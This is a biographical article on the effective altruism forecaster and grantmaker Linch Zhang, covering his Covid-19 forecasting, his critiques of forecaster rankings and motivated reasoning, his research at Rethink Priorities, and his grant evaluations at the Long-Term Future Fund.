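# Linch Zhang: forecaster, longtermist researcher, grantmaker and writer

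## From software engineering to Covid-19 forecasting, to 2020

Linchuan (Linch) Zhang is a forecaster, researcher, grantmaker and writer in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and the organisations built around it. He worked as a software engineer at Google before his forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic made him known in the movement in 2020. Much of his later work belongs to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. His main roles are:

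- Before 2020: software engineer at Google.
- From March 2020: forecaster on Metaculus, a public website where people forecast set questions and compete for rank by score.
- By December 2020: staff researcher at Rethink Priorities, an EA research organisation, working on forecasting and longtermist research.
- Until 2026: fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that closed that year.
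- From July 2025: writer of the newsletter The Linchpin.
- By 2026: visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, according to Forethought's *Linch Zhang*, a short staff biography.

Zhang became known for judgmental forecasting, which means using human judgment to put probabilities on well-defined future events, then scoring them against what happened. Forecasters aim for calibration, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common overall measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

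### Before the pandemic

Zhang (2020) described his earlier career in *I'm Linch Zhang, an amateur COVID-19 forecaster and generalist EA. AMA*, a question-and-answer post of 30 June on the movement's discussion forum. He studied economics and mathematics as an undergraduate, interned in data science at the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods in its early days, and then wrote software at Google. He had not majored in computer science, and he talked to people about programming at least 20 times before his first programming job.

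Outside work he organised EA meetups and outreach projects, and ran what he called the largest page of utilitarian memes on Facebook. He also published long interviews in the Huffington Post with people in the movement. One of these, *The poker pro who wants to save the world* (Zhang, 2016), is an interview with the professional poker player Liv Boeree about Raising for Effective Giving, which encourages poker players to donate part of their winnings to highly effective charities. Zhang returned four years later to a remark of Boeree's that was not in the published interview, using it to interpret a ranking of his own.

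### Forecasting Covid-19

Zhang started forecasting seriously in early March 2020. He had attended forecasting meetups run by a co-organiser of his local EA group and had practised on a calibration game from the funder Open Philanthropy. Before committing more time, he called two people he knew in the field, the Metaculus moderator Daniel Filan and the forecaster David Manheim. By 30 June he ranked 11th among more than 1,000 people on Metaculus's Covid-19 questions.

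He thought the early pandemic was a close to ideal setting for learning. The subject mattered, true and false information circulated together, and surprisingly few people were competing to get the answers right. Feedback was also fast, and he learned something from some questions several times a week.

He relied more on reading and revising than on modelling. He often made a few notes in a document and used a simple calculator, and he guessed that the people above him were more inclined to build small mathematical models. In March and April he updated his forecasts faster than most. At his most active, around late April and early May, he was following about 20 countries, tracking the course of the disease, the policies, and the ambiguities in the data. He also read nearly every passable paper on Covid-19 fatality rates that he could find. He considered this extreme and was not sure it was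 worth the effort, since much of the knowledge might have been a by-product with little effect on the forecasts.

The 20 countries gave Zhang cases to compare. He relied on the outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. If epidemic curves in 20 countries had the same shape, he needed good evidence before forecasting a different one for the next country. He learned almost nothing from the claim that "our country will be different", because people in many countries believed it. He admitted that this reasoning had failed for Japan and plausibly for Pakistan.

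He also preferred forecasting two to eight weeks out to making geopolitical forecasts over years or technological forecasts over decades, and he moved on to questions several months out once he had some confidence. He compared this to how he played games, preferring very high scores on easy levels to struggling with hard ones, and he called his reluctance to jump into harder problems something of a character flaw. He avoided elections, where he deferred to the polling site 538, and finance. The few times he had tried economic indicators, he did worse than even he expected, and he failed to predict the rise in US jobs in May.

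In an answer about what drives the spread of the virus, Zhang was about 90% confident that, over a few weeks, the best predictors of new cases were high-level facts such as how many people were currently infected and how fast that number was growing. Over two months or more, he was about 85% confident that the behaviour of governments and individuals would matter more than either current infections or the season. As evidence, he compared Latin America with East Asia, which had started with far more infections but was in a very different position by the end of April. He guessed that season could cut transmission by about 25%, but said that trying to study this had left him confused.

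By early July Zhang's forecasting had slowed, and he had last revised his oldest outstanding forecast more than 30 days before. This was partly because of fatigue, other hobbies and paid work. He was by then forecasting semi-professionally on narrower questions, and said in advance that he would not answer questions about that work. Rethink Priorities later described Covid-19 projects "including with superforecasters and University of Oxford researchers". Superforecasters are forecasters with exceptional records in competition. According to *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Muehlhauser, 2020), the professional superforecasters at the company Good Judgment qualified by being in the most accurate 1–2% of a large group. Neither Zhang's post nor the Rethink Priorities biography names the projects or reports how the forecasts turned out, so the public evidence of his accuracy in 2020 is mostly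 his Metaculus ranking.

### How much the ranking meant

Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, asked what made Zhang a better forecaster than the 989 or more people ranked below him. Zhang first replied that he did not believe he was better than all of them, and that he would not have been surprised to be better than some of the people ranked above him.

One of his reasons was that the ranking rested on too few independent questions. Suppose an event has an 85% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% and another 80%. They are equally far off and have the same expected Brier score, 0.13. If the event happens, though, the first forecaster scores better, with 0.01 against 0.04. Over many unrelated questions, this luck cancels out. But Covid-19 questions were related, so a person who expected a severe spring could be right or wrong about cases, deaths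 and hospital admissions together.

The scores also combined activity with accuracy. Zhang thought every leaderboard has to do this, because otherwise people who were overconfident and right on a handful of questions would fill the top places. But a superb forecaster who answered fewer than ten Covid-19 questions and then left would go unnoticed.

Finally, he could choose which leaderboard to cite. He ranked outside the top 50 on Metaculus overall, outside the top 20 in some of its smaller Covid-19 tournaments, and inside the top 10 in others. He had an excuse for each poor result, such as having joined only four months earlier, but said that a person gets only so many excuses.

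Boeree had remarked that luck plays such a large part in poker that professionals do better to judge one another by the respect of their peers than by money, even though money looks like an objective measure of skill. Zhang concluded that, at worst, he could be moderately confident of being somewhat above average at medium-term predictions of a new pandemic. His best guess was higher, and he expected some of the skill to carry over to other subjects. He was willing to use rankings as a rough test of minimal competence, and thought people should probably not put much trust in forecasters below the 50th percentile in a subject, and maybe not in those below the 90th.

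Zhang attributed his rank first to answering more questions than most people and updating faster. He then listed a feel for probability (17% and 20%, or odds of 1 to 5 and 1 to 4, felt very different to him), a reluctance to shift towards arguments he did not find plausible, and caring about his score. He put knowledge of Covid-19 last. These are his own guesses, but they fit his warning about the scores, since answering more questions and updating sooner would also move a merely decent forecaster up the rankings.

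Zhang had named Lukas Gloor among the forecasters who plausibly understood the causes behind the pandemic better than he did. Gloor won the first round of Metaculus's Li Wenliang tournament, which had around 52 questions and ran from late February until early June. Like Zhang, he avoided complex models, looked for countries where a similar situation had already played out, and adjusted by intuition. Forecasting also took up much of his time, as it had Zhang's. He spent several hours a day on the news, worried about keeping his forecasts current, and was relieved when the tournament ended. Some of his forecasts went wrong once he stopped following developments daily.

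Gloor also had a few broad beliefs that affected his forecasts on many questions. In early March he was somewhat confident that the infection fatality rate was not below 0.5%, and his overall view of the pandemic changed very little after the middle of that month. Forming a good overall view takes skill, but because the same beliefs affected many forecasts, the 52 questions amount to fewer than 52 separate tests of that skill.

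Gloor and Zhang disagreed about how far a forecaster should follow the crowd. Gloor twice lost many points by staying close to the middle on questions where other forecasters gave a low probability and he had no particular reason to differ. He decided that he should have adopted their number. Zhang was mostly opposed to moving strongly towards other people's predictions because he worried about information cascades, in which forecasters copy one another and the crowd's number stops reflecting independent judgment. His approach protects the value of the collective forecast, although Gloor's is better for an individual's score. Zhang said he might act differently if he were advising a decision-maker.

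### The lessons of October 2020

Three months later, Zhang extended his doubts about his own rank to forecasters in general. In *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (Linch, 2020), posted under his first name, he argued above all that the EA community overrates forecasters and superforecasters. People in the movement would ask him for a prediction, he would think briefly and say something like "I dunno, 10%?", and they would base decisions on the figure as if it were fully informed. He thought this was clearly wrong, and that a reasonable person who had spent 10 or 100 times as long on the question should trust their own judgment much more than his.

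He described good forecasters as fairly smart people who do the homework and have an intuitive sense of probability. Those traits are useful, but they are far from all one would want from a source of knowledge. He saw no clear line between certified superforecasters and other good forecasters. Before he took up forecasting, he trusted superforecasters much more than other people in EA; afterwards, he treated their views as one important part of his thinking.

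Zhang's criticism applied only to EA. He noted that almost nobody in society at large trusts generalist forecasters, and he considered the movement's attitude an improvement. He based the criticism on his own conversations, which cannot show how common the mistake was. Reliance on superforecasters also extended to funding. In March 2020, Muehlhauser announced that Open Philanthropy had contracted Good Judgment to expand its pandemic forecasts, hoping to help health planners and save lives.

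Zhang's remaining lessons were about how to think. He had found that a good outside view is hard to construct, because several comparisons may apply to one situation and someone has to weigh them. People in EA tended to treat this as the easy part. He believed most people trust centralised data more than they should in new situations. He also defended intuition. The cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, was supposed to measure how well people override their first response, but he cited a study in which people who did well on it also gave more accurate first answers under time pressure. He allowed that the study might not replicate.

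He thought most of his own mistakes were emotional. In July he had listed some of them: doubling down against contrary evidence, overreacting to minor news after being burned, and changing a forecast after a conversation because it seemed rude to ignore the other person. If he was right, introspection might improve his forecasts more than studying more statistics would. Manheim replied at the time that his own calibration also suffered when he felt invested in an answer, but that clearer patterns can emerge as people forecast in more fields.

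### What forecasts are good for

Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. In July Zhang described forecasting as one step in a longer process. First, somebody has to notice an uncertainty that matters to a decision, gather data, and turn the uncertainty into a question with a definite answer. After the forecast, somebody has to explain it to the people who need it and check the result. Leaderboards measure only the forecasting step. He thought the movement had more forecasting talent than it had uses for at the time, but was short of skill in writing questions.

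Forecasting questions are difficult to write because making a question precise tends to change its subject. Manheim's example was that people care about the total number of infections, but a tournament can settle a question about confirmed cases much more easily. Mark Xu went further, with the example of a person who wants to know how strictly to quarantine. That depends on how bad the pandemic will be, which a question-writer then turns into a death rate or a vaccine date. Xu suggested that the resulting question leaves out most of what the person cared about.

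Matt Lerner, who had been forecasting for a few months, drew a different conclusion in the comments on Linch's October post. He agreed that EA overrated the predictions, and he thought forecasting was more valuable as training in reasoning and as a common language for discussing possible futures. He felt that his own reasoning had improved somewhat, and he wanted to see empirical work on the question.

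Zhang agreed with much of this. He compared forecasting to the philosopher Derek Parfit's use of imaginary cases, which can reveal what we believe even when they cannot reveal what is true. Writing down a probability makes a belief explicit and lets a person check whether it fits their other beliefs. He added that society as a whole undervalues forecasting and that EA undervalues several niches within it. Both men's only evidence for the training benefit was personal experience. If they were right, though, making forecasts could benefit a person even if nobody else should rely on them.

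### Small probabilities and existential risk

Zhang's most technical objection to superforecasting concerned very unlikely events. He pointed out that a forecaster's Brier score is basically the same whether they give 0% or 1% to something with a 1% chance of happening. The table's last column gives the penalty under a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

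| Forecast, when the true chance is 1% | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0100 | Unlimited |
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |

The better forecast gains 0.0001 on average, a gap that chance easily outweighs. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, there is about a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% every time finishes ahead. A logarithmic score gives that forecaster an infinite penalty as soon as one event occurs. Zhang did not present logarithmic scoring as a general solution. In June he had said that one of the topics he most wanted to discuss was why it is not always the best measure.

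The difference between 0% and 1% matters a great deal for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A 1% chance of extinction would justify large efforts to prevent it. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent Brier score and still give no useful guidance on these risks. Forecasts of extinction also couldn't be scored if it happened, because nobody would be alive to score them.

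In June, Stephen Clare asked whether forecasting was feasible on timescales relevant to existential risk, given that most of the well-known research covered questions of one to six months. Zhang put off answering so he could think about it. Another commenter quoted Luke Muehlhauser's review of past forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser had found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and most offered no baseline for comparison. In August, Zhang agreed that the problem was hard but remained optimistic that such forecasting could plausibly be useful.

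In October he said he was "pretty suspicious" of Metaculus's estimates for existential and global catastrophic risks, including its Ragnarok series of questions, and did not think that researchers in the field should strongly defer to them. He did think that most researchers working on those questions should read the forecasts and the comments beneath them. He and another commenter, Matthew van der Merwe, both noted that Metaculus's question on the date of artificial general intelligence defined the term quite differently from the way people in EA usually meant it. The criteria included a score on a school mathematics exam and exploring every room in an old Atari game.

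Later work produced many more estimates of this kind. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, 89 of them superforecasters. A larger panel makes the estimates less dependent on any one person's guess, but it cannot provide the record of past outcomes that let Metaculus rank Zhang on Covid-19 within four months.

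## Research at Rethink Priorities on forecasting and the long-term future

By December 2020 Zhang worked at Rethink Priorities, which Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded to do research for funders and other key decision-makers in EA. The organization's research ranged from the number of farmed animals to the risk of nuclear winter. Zhang's 2020 posts had questioned how much weight people should put on forecasters. At Rethink Priorities he turned to how research and forecasts could improve decisions, and how to tell whether they had.

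### His role

When Zhang arrived, Rethink Priorities was relaunching its longtermist work. It expected to start 2021 with about $121,000 reserved for that work and wanted another $403,000 to $414,000. Zhang had forecast the organisation's fundraising in late October and thought longtermism was more likely than the other areas to miss its target, mainly because the team was new and had little published work to show donors. His forecasts were uncertain, with 90% ranges spanning about a factor of ten. By December he thought they had been too pessimistic, and that he had underrated how much a forecast can affect the outcome, since the directors might act on it.

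The Long-Term Future Fund, which Zhang later helped to run, gave Rethink Priorities a sum equal to about a sixth of the gap. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $70,000 for research on global security, forecasting and public communication, with a payout date of 2 April 2021. The report covers grants made since November, so the fund may have approved this one some months before paying it. Zhang was not one of the fund's six managers at the time.

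In November 2021 Rethink Priorities listed two longtermist researchers. Zhang worked on forecasting and AI governance, and Michael Aird worked on nuclear war and AI governance. Its longtermist work then grew quickly. In 2022 Rethink Priorities spent about $7.5 million and devoted 36% of its research time to longtermism, the same share as animal welfare.

Zhang was partly responsible for hiring. In October 2021 he answered applicants' questions in public but refused private calls about the job, because he might accidentally reveal the selection criteria to people in his network. From early 2022 he led a new General Longtermism team. He wrote the team's review of that year in the first person, partly to stay accountable for his decisions. He later said he had never really wanted to be a manager, and had taken the job partly because he saw management capacity as an important bottleneck.

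It is unclear when Zhang left Rethink Priorities. The latest record of him there is from spring 2023, when Snodin set out plans for the same team, under its new name, in *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy*. By then Zhang was pursuing a separate research agenda on longtermist strategy. By 2026 Forethought described him as a former Rethink Priorities researcher.

### The motivated reasoning critique

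EA organisations often estimate how much good their own work does. Zhang (2021) argued in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* that such estimates were probably too generous.

Motivated reasoning means working harder to find support for what one wishes were true. It is hard to catch because each step can look sensible. Zhang quoted a consultant who reread an old cost-effectiveness study of a client's medical device and found that almost every judgement slightly favoured the device. Small biases like these compound, so if ten inputs are multiplied together and each is 10% too generous, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be.

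Zhang then argued that a community can be biased even if all its members are honest. Suppose 100 people make unbiased guesses about the value of cryptocurrency. Those who guess highest start companies and do most of the talking. Similarly, the people who say that jobs at EA organisations do a lot of good are mostly people who hold those jobs. Zhang shared that belief and counted it as part of the problem. He thought the movement was especially prone to this bias because its members often have strong ideological reasons to expect a particular answer, get slow feedback and rarely hear from outsiders they respect.

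He looked for the bias in practice by considering the direction of mistakes. Careless errors should raise some estimates and lower others, but motivated ones should mostly raise them, so closer checks should usually bring the numbers down. He found several cases that fitted this pattern. When a researcher at Open Philanthropy followed up some of the career changes that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours had counted among its biggest successes, some of the people said it had played a significantly smaller role than it claimed. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, discounted future donations by 3.5% a year in 2015, when other EA organisations were using something like 10–20%. A donation of $1,000 made in ten years counts as $709 today at a rate of 3.5%, but only $386 at 10%.

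This is weak evidence, and Zhang claimed only that it was what one would expect if the bias were common. When a reader objected that his examples were subject to selection bias, Zhang agreed and said the theoretical part of the post was stronger than the empirical part. Estimates can also fall for a more innocent reason. If donors compare ten equally good charities using honest but noisy estimates, the one that comes top will usually have been overestimated, and a second look will tend to lower its score. A commenter from Open Philanthropy disputed Zhang's claim that internal evaluations rarely if ever come out negative, saying that every AI-related project they had examined looked nearly as likely to do harm as good.

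Zhang's most concrete remedy was for the community to pay outsiders to evaluate its main organisations. He left Open Philanthropy off his list of candidates because almost everyone in the movement depended on its money, and he did not think an independent evaluation was realistic.

The most damaging criticism was that Zhang had picked the wrong target. A year later, he reported that critics had told him privately that a small number of people make the most important decisions and that he had mostly criticised others. They also said that the movement's bigger failing was arguably what it never tried, which a review of existing projects cannot reveal. Zhang accepted both points but added that private reasoning and inaction are hard to criticise. He knew of no decision that the post had improved and concluded that it was probably not worth the time he had spent on it. One commenter thought this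 too harsh, since 11 other forum posts had cited the post and readers might have changed course without telling him. Zhang replied that in such a small movement he would have heard of at least one large change.

### What a researcher is worth

A month after publishing the critique, Zhang made the kind of estimate it warned about. Someone working with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small EA research group, asked how much more good they would do at Rethink Priorities. Zhang gave a number, but suggested that skills and motivation probably mattered more than direct impact at that stage of a career.

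He started with projects meant to advise funders, and guessed how much they improved the funders' decisions. Depending on the assumptions, the average value of a researcher ranged from the mid six figures to the high seven figures in dollars, with a median of $1–2 million a year that he called "not very robust". He also put the chance that the work did net harm at more than 5%.

As a check, he compared this with the movement's total spending of about $400 million a year. Rethink Priorities had had about 12 full-time researchers six months earlier, which gives the following shares:

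| Value per researcher per year | Value of 12 researchers | Share of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $6 million | 1.5% |
| $1 million | $12 million | 3% |
| $2 million | $24 million | 6% |
| $8 million | $96 million | 24% |

Zhang found 1.5% much easier to defend than the roughly 25% implied by the top of his range. But his median implies 3–6%, two to four times the share he was comfortable with. He explained this partly by saying that some research would influence two to five years of funding, so a single year's spending was too small a comparison. Aird also worked part-time for a different EA fund and was about indifferent between spending an extra hour there or at Rethink Priorities. Another check, which valued Aird's time by his work at the fund, gave a figure near the top of the range.

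Zhang then adjusted the estimate down because, if he turned down one applicant, another might do the job almost as well, and up because joining a growing organisation early makes a hire more valuable. He thought the upward adjustment was slightly stronger and settled on about $2.2 million, meaning that a year of work by a junior longtermist researcher would be worth about as much as adding that sum to the movement's capital. He warned that the extra digit did not mean he was more confident in the figure.

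Aird objected that readers could take this to mean that guiding a dollar to a good use is worth as much as adding one. The value of guidance depends on where the dollar would have gone otherwise, which might be somewhere harmful, somewhere slightly worse or nowhere for a while. Zhang agreed that the two are different and said that he had therefore counted only part of the money guided, maybe 20–50% depending on the funder. At those rates, $2 million of value requires improving decisions about $4–10 million.

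He conceded two other weaknesses. Grantmakers usually stand between donors and projects, so he might have counted some value twice. His method also assumed that the movement's priorities were basically reasonable, which he did not believe. Aird stood by the distinction but withdrew his tentative view about which kind of dollar was worth more.

### Why short-range forecasts might reduce existential risk

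In March 2022 Zhang took up the narrower question of how forecasts could help people working on existential risk. Zhang (2022) began *Early-warning Forecasting Center* by noting that most forecasting work was short-range, which he defined loosely as about one week to three years ahead, while most arguments for forecasting's importance appealed to long-range forecasting, more than ten years ahead.

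Zhang did not know whether people can forecast well over decades, or whether existing methods suit the task, so he made an argument that does not depend on either. A catastrophe may be decades away, but eventually it will be close enough for forecasters who look only a year ahead. If there are signs beforehand or in its early stages, good forecasters could give several weeks' warning, and people could then drop other work and do whatever would help most. Better questions and more hours of forecasting would therefore be useful even if nobody got better at predicting the distant future.

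Pandemics were Zhang's clearest example. If Covid-19 had killed everyone it infected, two or three weeks' notice would have let biosecurity researchers switch to working on the emergency, warn friends in government and perhaps isolate themselves. The argument was less clear for AI, because nobody yet knew which signs would mark a turning point. He hoped researchers would be much less confused within ten years, and wanted a trained forecasting organisation to be ready by then.

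#### The proposed centre

The organisation he had in mind would employ 50 to 1,000 people and work like a hedge fund, turning large amounts of data into probabilities instead of prices. Most of the staff would build data systems, follow the news and write precise questions rather than forecast. Some forecasters would review each question every three to twelve months. Others would watch for signals, such as an unusual number of pneumonia cases in one city, and a rapid team would try to update the forecasts within 24 hours. If the probability of a catastrophe passed a set threshold, the organisation would alert a trusted funder such as Open Philanthropy.

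Zhang considered using a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. He thought markets wasted effort with fewer than about 1,000 forecasters, and noted that few companies organise their own staff as a market. He also wanted forecasts to be private by default, partly because some could contain dangerous information and partly to give altruistic groups a knowledge advantage. Housing the centre in a government would give it more power to respond, but he guessed that the loss of control would outweigh this benefit.

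In a companion post he was cautious about spreading forecasting skill more widely. He was only about 60% confident that improving the public's reasoning about the future would do more good than harm, while many people he spoke to seemed to be at 80–90%. He again worried that altruistic groups would lose their advantage.

#### Objections to the proposal

The proposal depends on people acting on the warning. Zhang admitted that the movement's record was poor. Many of its members had recognised early that Covid-19 was serious, and some bought masks and food, but few did much to limit the crisis in its first days. He thought they had also failed to prepare for the war in Ukraine, even though some had seen it coming. One variant of the proposal therefore paired the forecasters with a crisis response team.

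False alarms would make this harder. If a well-calibrated centre raised the alarm whenever the risk reached 5%, 19 out of 20 alarms would be false, and people might stop responding. The centre would also be estimating very small probabilities, and Zhang had already said that the usual scores reveal little about a forecaster's skill at this.

In the strongest reply, a commenter said that Zhang had explained how to improve short-range forecasting but had not shown that it was useful. The commenter asked for other questions worth forecasting, examples of actions that the extra time would make possible, and an estimate of the value of those actions. A second commenter agreed that the argument depended entirely on one hypothetical case, but thought it a good case to examine. Zhang conceded that his original title, *Why short-range forecasting can be useful for longtermism*, misdescribed the post,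 and he changed it. Rethink Priorities' list of his publications, *Linchuan Zhang*, still uses the old title.

He also tried to apply the idea to his own argument by paying the forecasting consultancy Sage to write questions about the post's main points of disagreement. When asked later how it had gone, he said Sage had written some questions but he had never got around to reviewing them. In November 2024, a funding memo for Sentinel, a project that combines forecasting with emergency response, linked to Zhang's proposal. Sentinel resembles the variant with a crisis team, but the link does not show that the project grew out of his post.

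### The 2026 dispute over funding

Four years later, Abramovitch (2026) extended the demand for evidence to the whole field, arguing in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that EA funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results. Marcus Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, so he stood to gain status if people valued the skill. He compared forecasting to cryptocurrency because enthusiasts of both look for problems to solve with their tool. Funders in other areas could point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but he knew of almost no forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision. He believed the funding continued because forecasting was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

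The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute answered in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, and declared an obvious interest. He wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised US national security officials, but could not publish most of the details. His clearest public example of its impact was a tournament on existential risk that had partly inspired a funder's call for better AI benchmarks. He admitted that the impact was still far short of his hopes, and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI. A commenter added that influence could be harmful, and thought superforecasters in that tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI far too low for anyone to base decisions on their figure.

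Other replies to Abramovitch's post separated kinds of work that he had grouped together. A forecaster at the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice to organisations, agreed that too much money had gone to platforms and research, but thought philanthropists had barely tried funding work with decision-makers. A superforecaster at the charity adviser Founders Pledge saw little value in more precision, because no important institution would act differently on 63% than on 65%. The superforecaster thought the benefit came from having to write clear questions and bring disagreements into the open.

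Abramovitch suggested asking three smart people instead. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects forecasts of social science results, replied that this was itself forecasting, and that research had shown how to do it better. In her data, averaging forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of the rest, leaving about 16% of the original error. This is good evidence that forecasts can become more accurate, but Abramovitch's complaint was about whether they improve decisions.

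The commenters also discussed Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but kept making key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. One commenter said the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million a year in forecasting grants in 2026 and 2027.

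His criticism applies less directly to Zhang's centre than to the platforms. He wrote that if forecasting worked, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or markets on important questions, and Zhang had proposed a team. But a centre that kept its forecasts private would have the same trouble as the Forecasting Research Institute in proving its worth to outsiders.

One commenter did cite Zhang's work at Rethink Priorities on a comparison of cost studies of cultured meat, which is grown from cells. The studies differed on questions such as the cost of nutrients at scale and whether the equipment had to meet pharmaceutical standards. The commenter thought this work and Open Philanthropy's had plausibly improved how millions of dollars were allocated, by showing how hard the technology would be and leaving more money for alternatives such as cage-free campaigns. Another participant was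 unsure whether the work had moved people's views in the right direction.

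## Grantmaking at the Long-Term Future Fund

In January 2022, while still a full-time researcher at Rethink Priorities, Zhang became a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, one of several charitable funds within EA Funds. Fund managers evaluate applications and vote or advise on which to fund. The fund specialised in small, early-stage and speculative projects, and many of its grants went to individuals, such as a student who needed a few months' income to move into AI safety. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants from the fund since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. The fund's remit was broadly longtermist, but in its last few years it mostly supported work on risks from AI.

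The fund grew quickly under Asya Bergal (abergal on the movement's forum), who became its chair in February 2021. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) reports that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Bergal had replaced three fixed application rounds a year with a form that was always open. The managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week around their other jobs. Caleb Parikh (calebp on the forum), who led EA Funds, was its only full-time employee.

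### Zhang's role

Zhang wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022) that he started at the fund around 15 January 2022. He was then a part-time guest manager, a temporary position. By August 2023 he was a permanent manager, though still a volunteer and occasional contractor.

His hours then rose. At the end of August 2023, EA Funds was buying more than half of his working time from Rethink Priorities, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), so he still worked at Rethink Priorities some months after the spring 2023 plans for his former team. In September, he described himself as roughly full-time at the fund, at least temporarily, in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023). *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) announced that he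 had joined EA Funds full-time. Forethought later listed him as a fund manager alongside his post there.

### From application to decision

The chair assigned each application to a principal investigator, the manager responsible for assessing its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Managers rejected some applications almost immediately because the projects had no plausible way of improving the long-term future. Zhang wrote in 2022 that he would not be surprised if managers rejected more than half of applications this way. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that passed this first check, which implies that about a quarter failed it.

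The principal investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. In practice, by 2023 most applications had one evaluator and a second look from Bergal. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), written by Zhang and Parikh, explains that managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, so they scored the clear cases less carefully. The scores were not estimates of how much good a grant would do per dollar.

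The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 that August. Bergal calculated that the 2.5 threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022.

When managers disagreed, the fund leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were fairly neutral, on the theory that one person's strong enthusiasm is more likely to signal a big success than everyone's mild approval. Averaging the managers' scores can have the same effect. With a threshold of 2.9, a grant with scores of 5, 2 and 2 would pass, but one with three scores of 2.5 would not.

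One such case was a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers doubted that it met the fund's bar. There were also worries that the group was doing too many things and that poor websites might put newcomers off the field. The grant passed in a vote.

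### Two grants Zhang evaluated

Zhang's first substantial investigation led to a $200,000 grant in February 2022 for the three founders of Manifold Markets. The grant paid them for four months to build a prediction site where users write questions and bet play money on the answers.

He favored the grant because he wanted three engineers of roughly Google quality to do more EA work, and because he thought the movement lacked software teams that worked well together. His reasons had little to do with prediction markets. Early users praised the site, and the founders were adding features much faster than other forecasting projects. He was unsure about the grant at first but felt really good about it in his March 2022 notes.

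By June 2023 he was less sure. The team was performing at or moderately above his expectations, but start-up valuations had fallen and EA had lost a substantial part of its funding, so $200,000 was a bigger sacrifice than it had seemed. He was still broadly glad that Manifold existed. Abramovitch later complained that forecasts rarely improve decisions. That complaint matters for Zhang's 2023 assessment, which relied partly on Manifold's value as training in how to think, but it would not have undermined his original case, which was a bet on the people.

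Zhang was the main evaluator of the other, much smaller grant, which gave $17,000 to an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. The fund had no technical expert in biosecurity, so he asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion and checked the reasoning with a researcher outside academia. Both were positive. He thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but was uncomfortable relying so heavily on advisers. He had also turned slightly against anonymous grants, which made up about 10% of the total, because he suspected some people asked for anonymity just to avoid the annoyance of having a public funder. Another manager disagreed.

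Zhang also published his reasons for a $71,000 grant to Solomon Sia to study how the US regulates prediction markets. He still thought the grant had been a good decision given what he knew, but was unsure how happy to be with the result.

### Why most applications got little attention

Zhang did not think most applications should get this much checking. In the 2022 post he argued that clearly good projects will get money anyway and clearly bad ones will not. A few of the projects in between might do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and these deserve a careful look. But most are borderline because they do not matter much either way, and checking them further would show at most whether they were slightly above or below the bar, and often not even that.

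The time also had better uses. Zhang believed the best grants were far better than the borderline ones, and cited another grantmaker's view that the top tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the bottom tenth. A manager might therefore achieve more by finding talented people, advising the strongest grantees, or thinking of a project and persuading someone to run it.

He applied the same reasoning to feedback. Changing someone's plans usually takes several conversations, and quick comments can do harm if people take them too seriously because they come from a funder. Most rejections of projects within the fund's scope also concerned the applicant's fit for the project, which is awkward to explain. Zhang enjoyed giving feedback and was sad about this conclusion. Rethink Priorities had struggled to raise money, and he felt that applicants in some sense deserved more serious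 consideration than they got.

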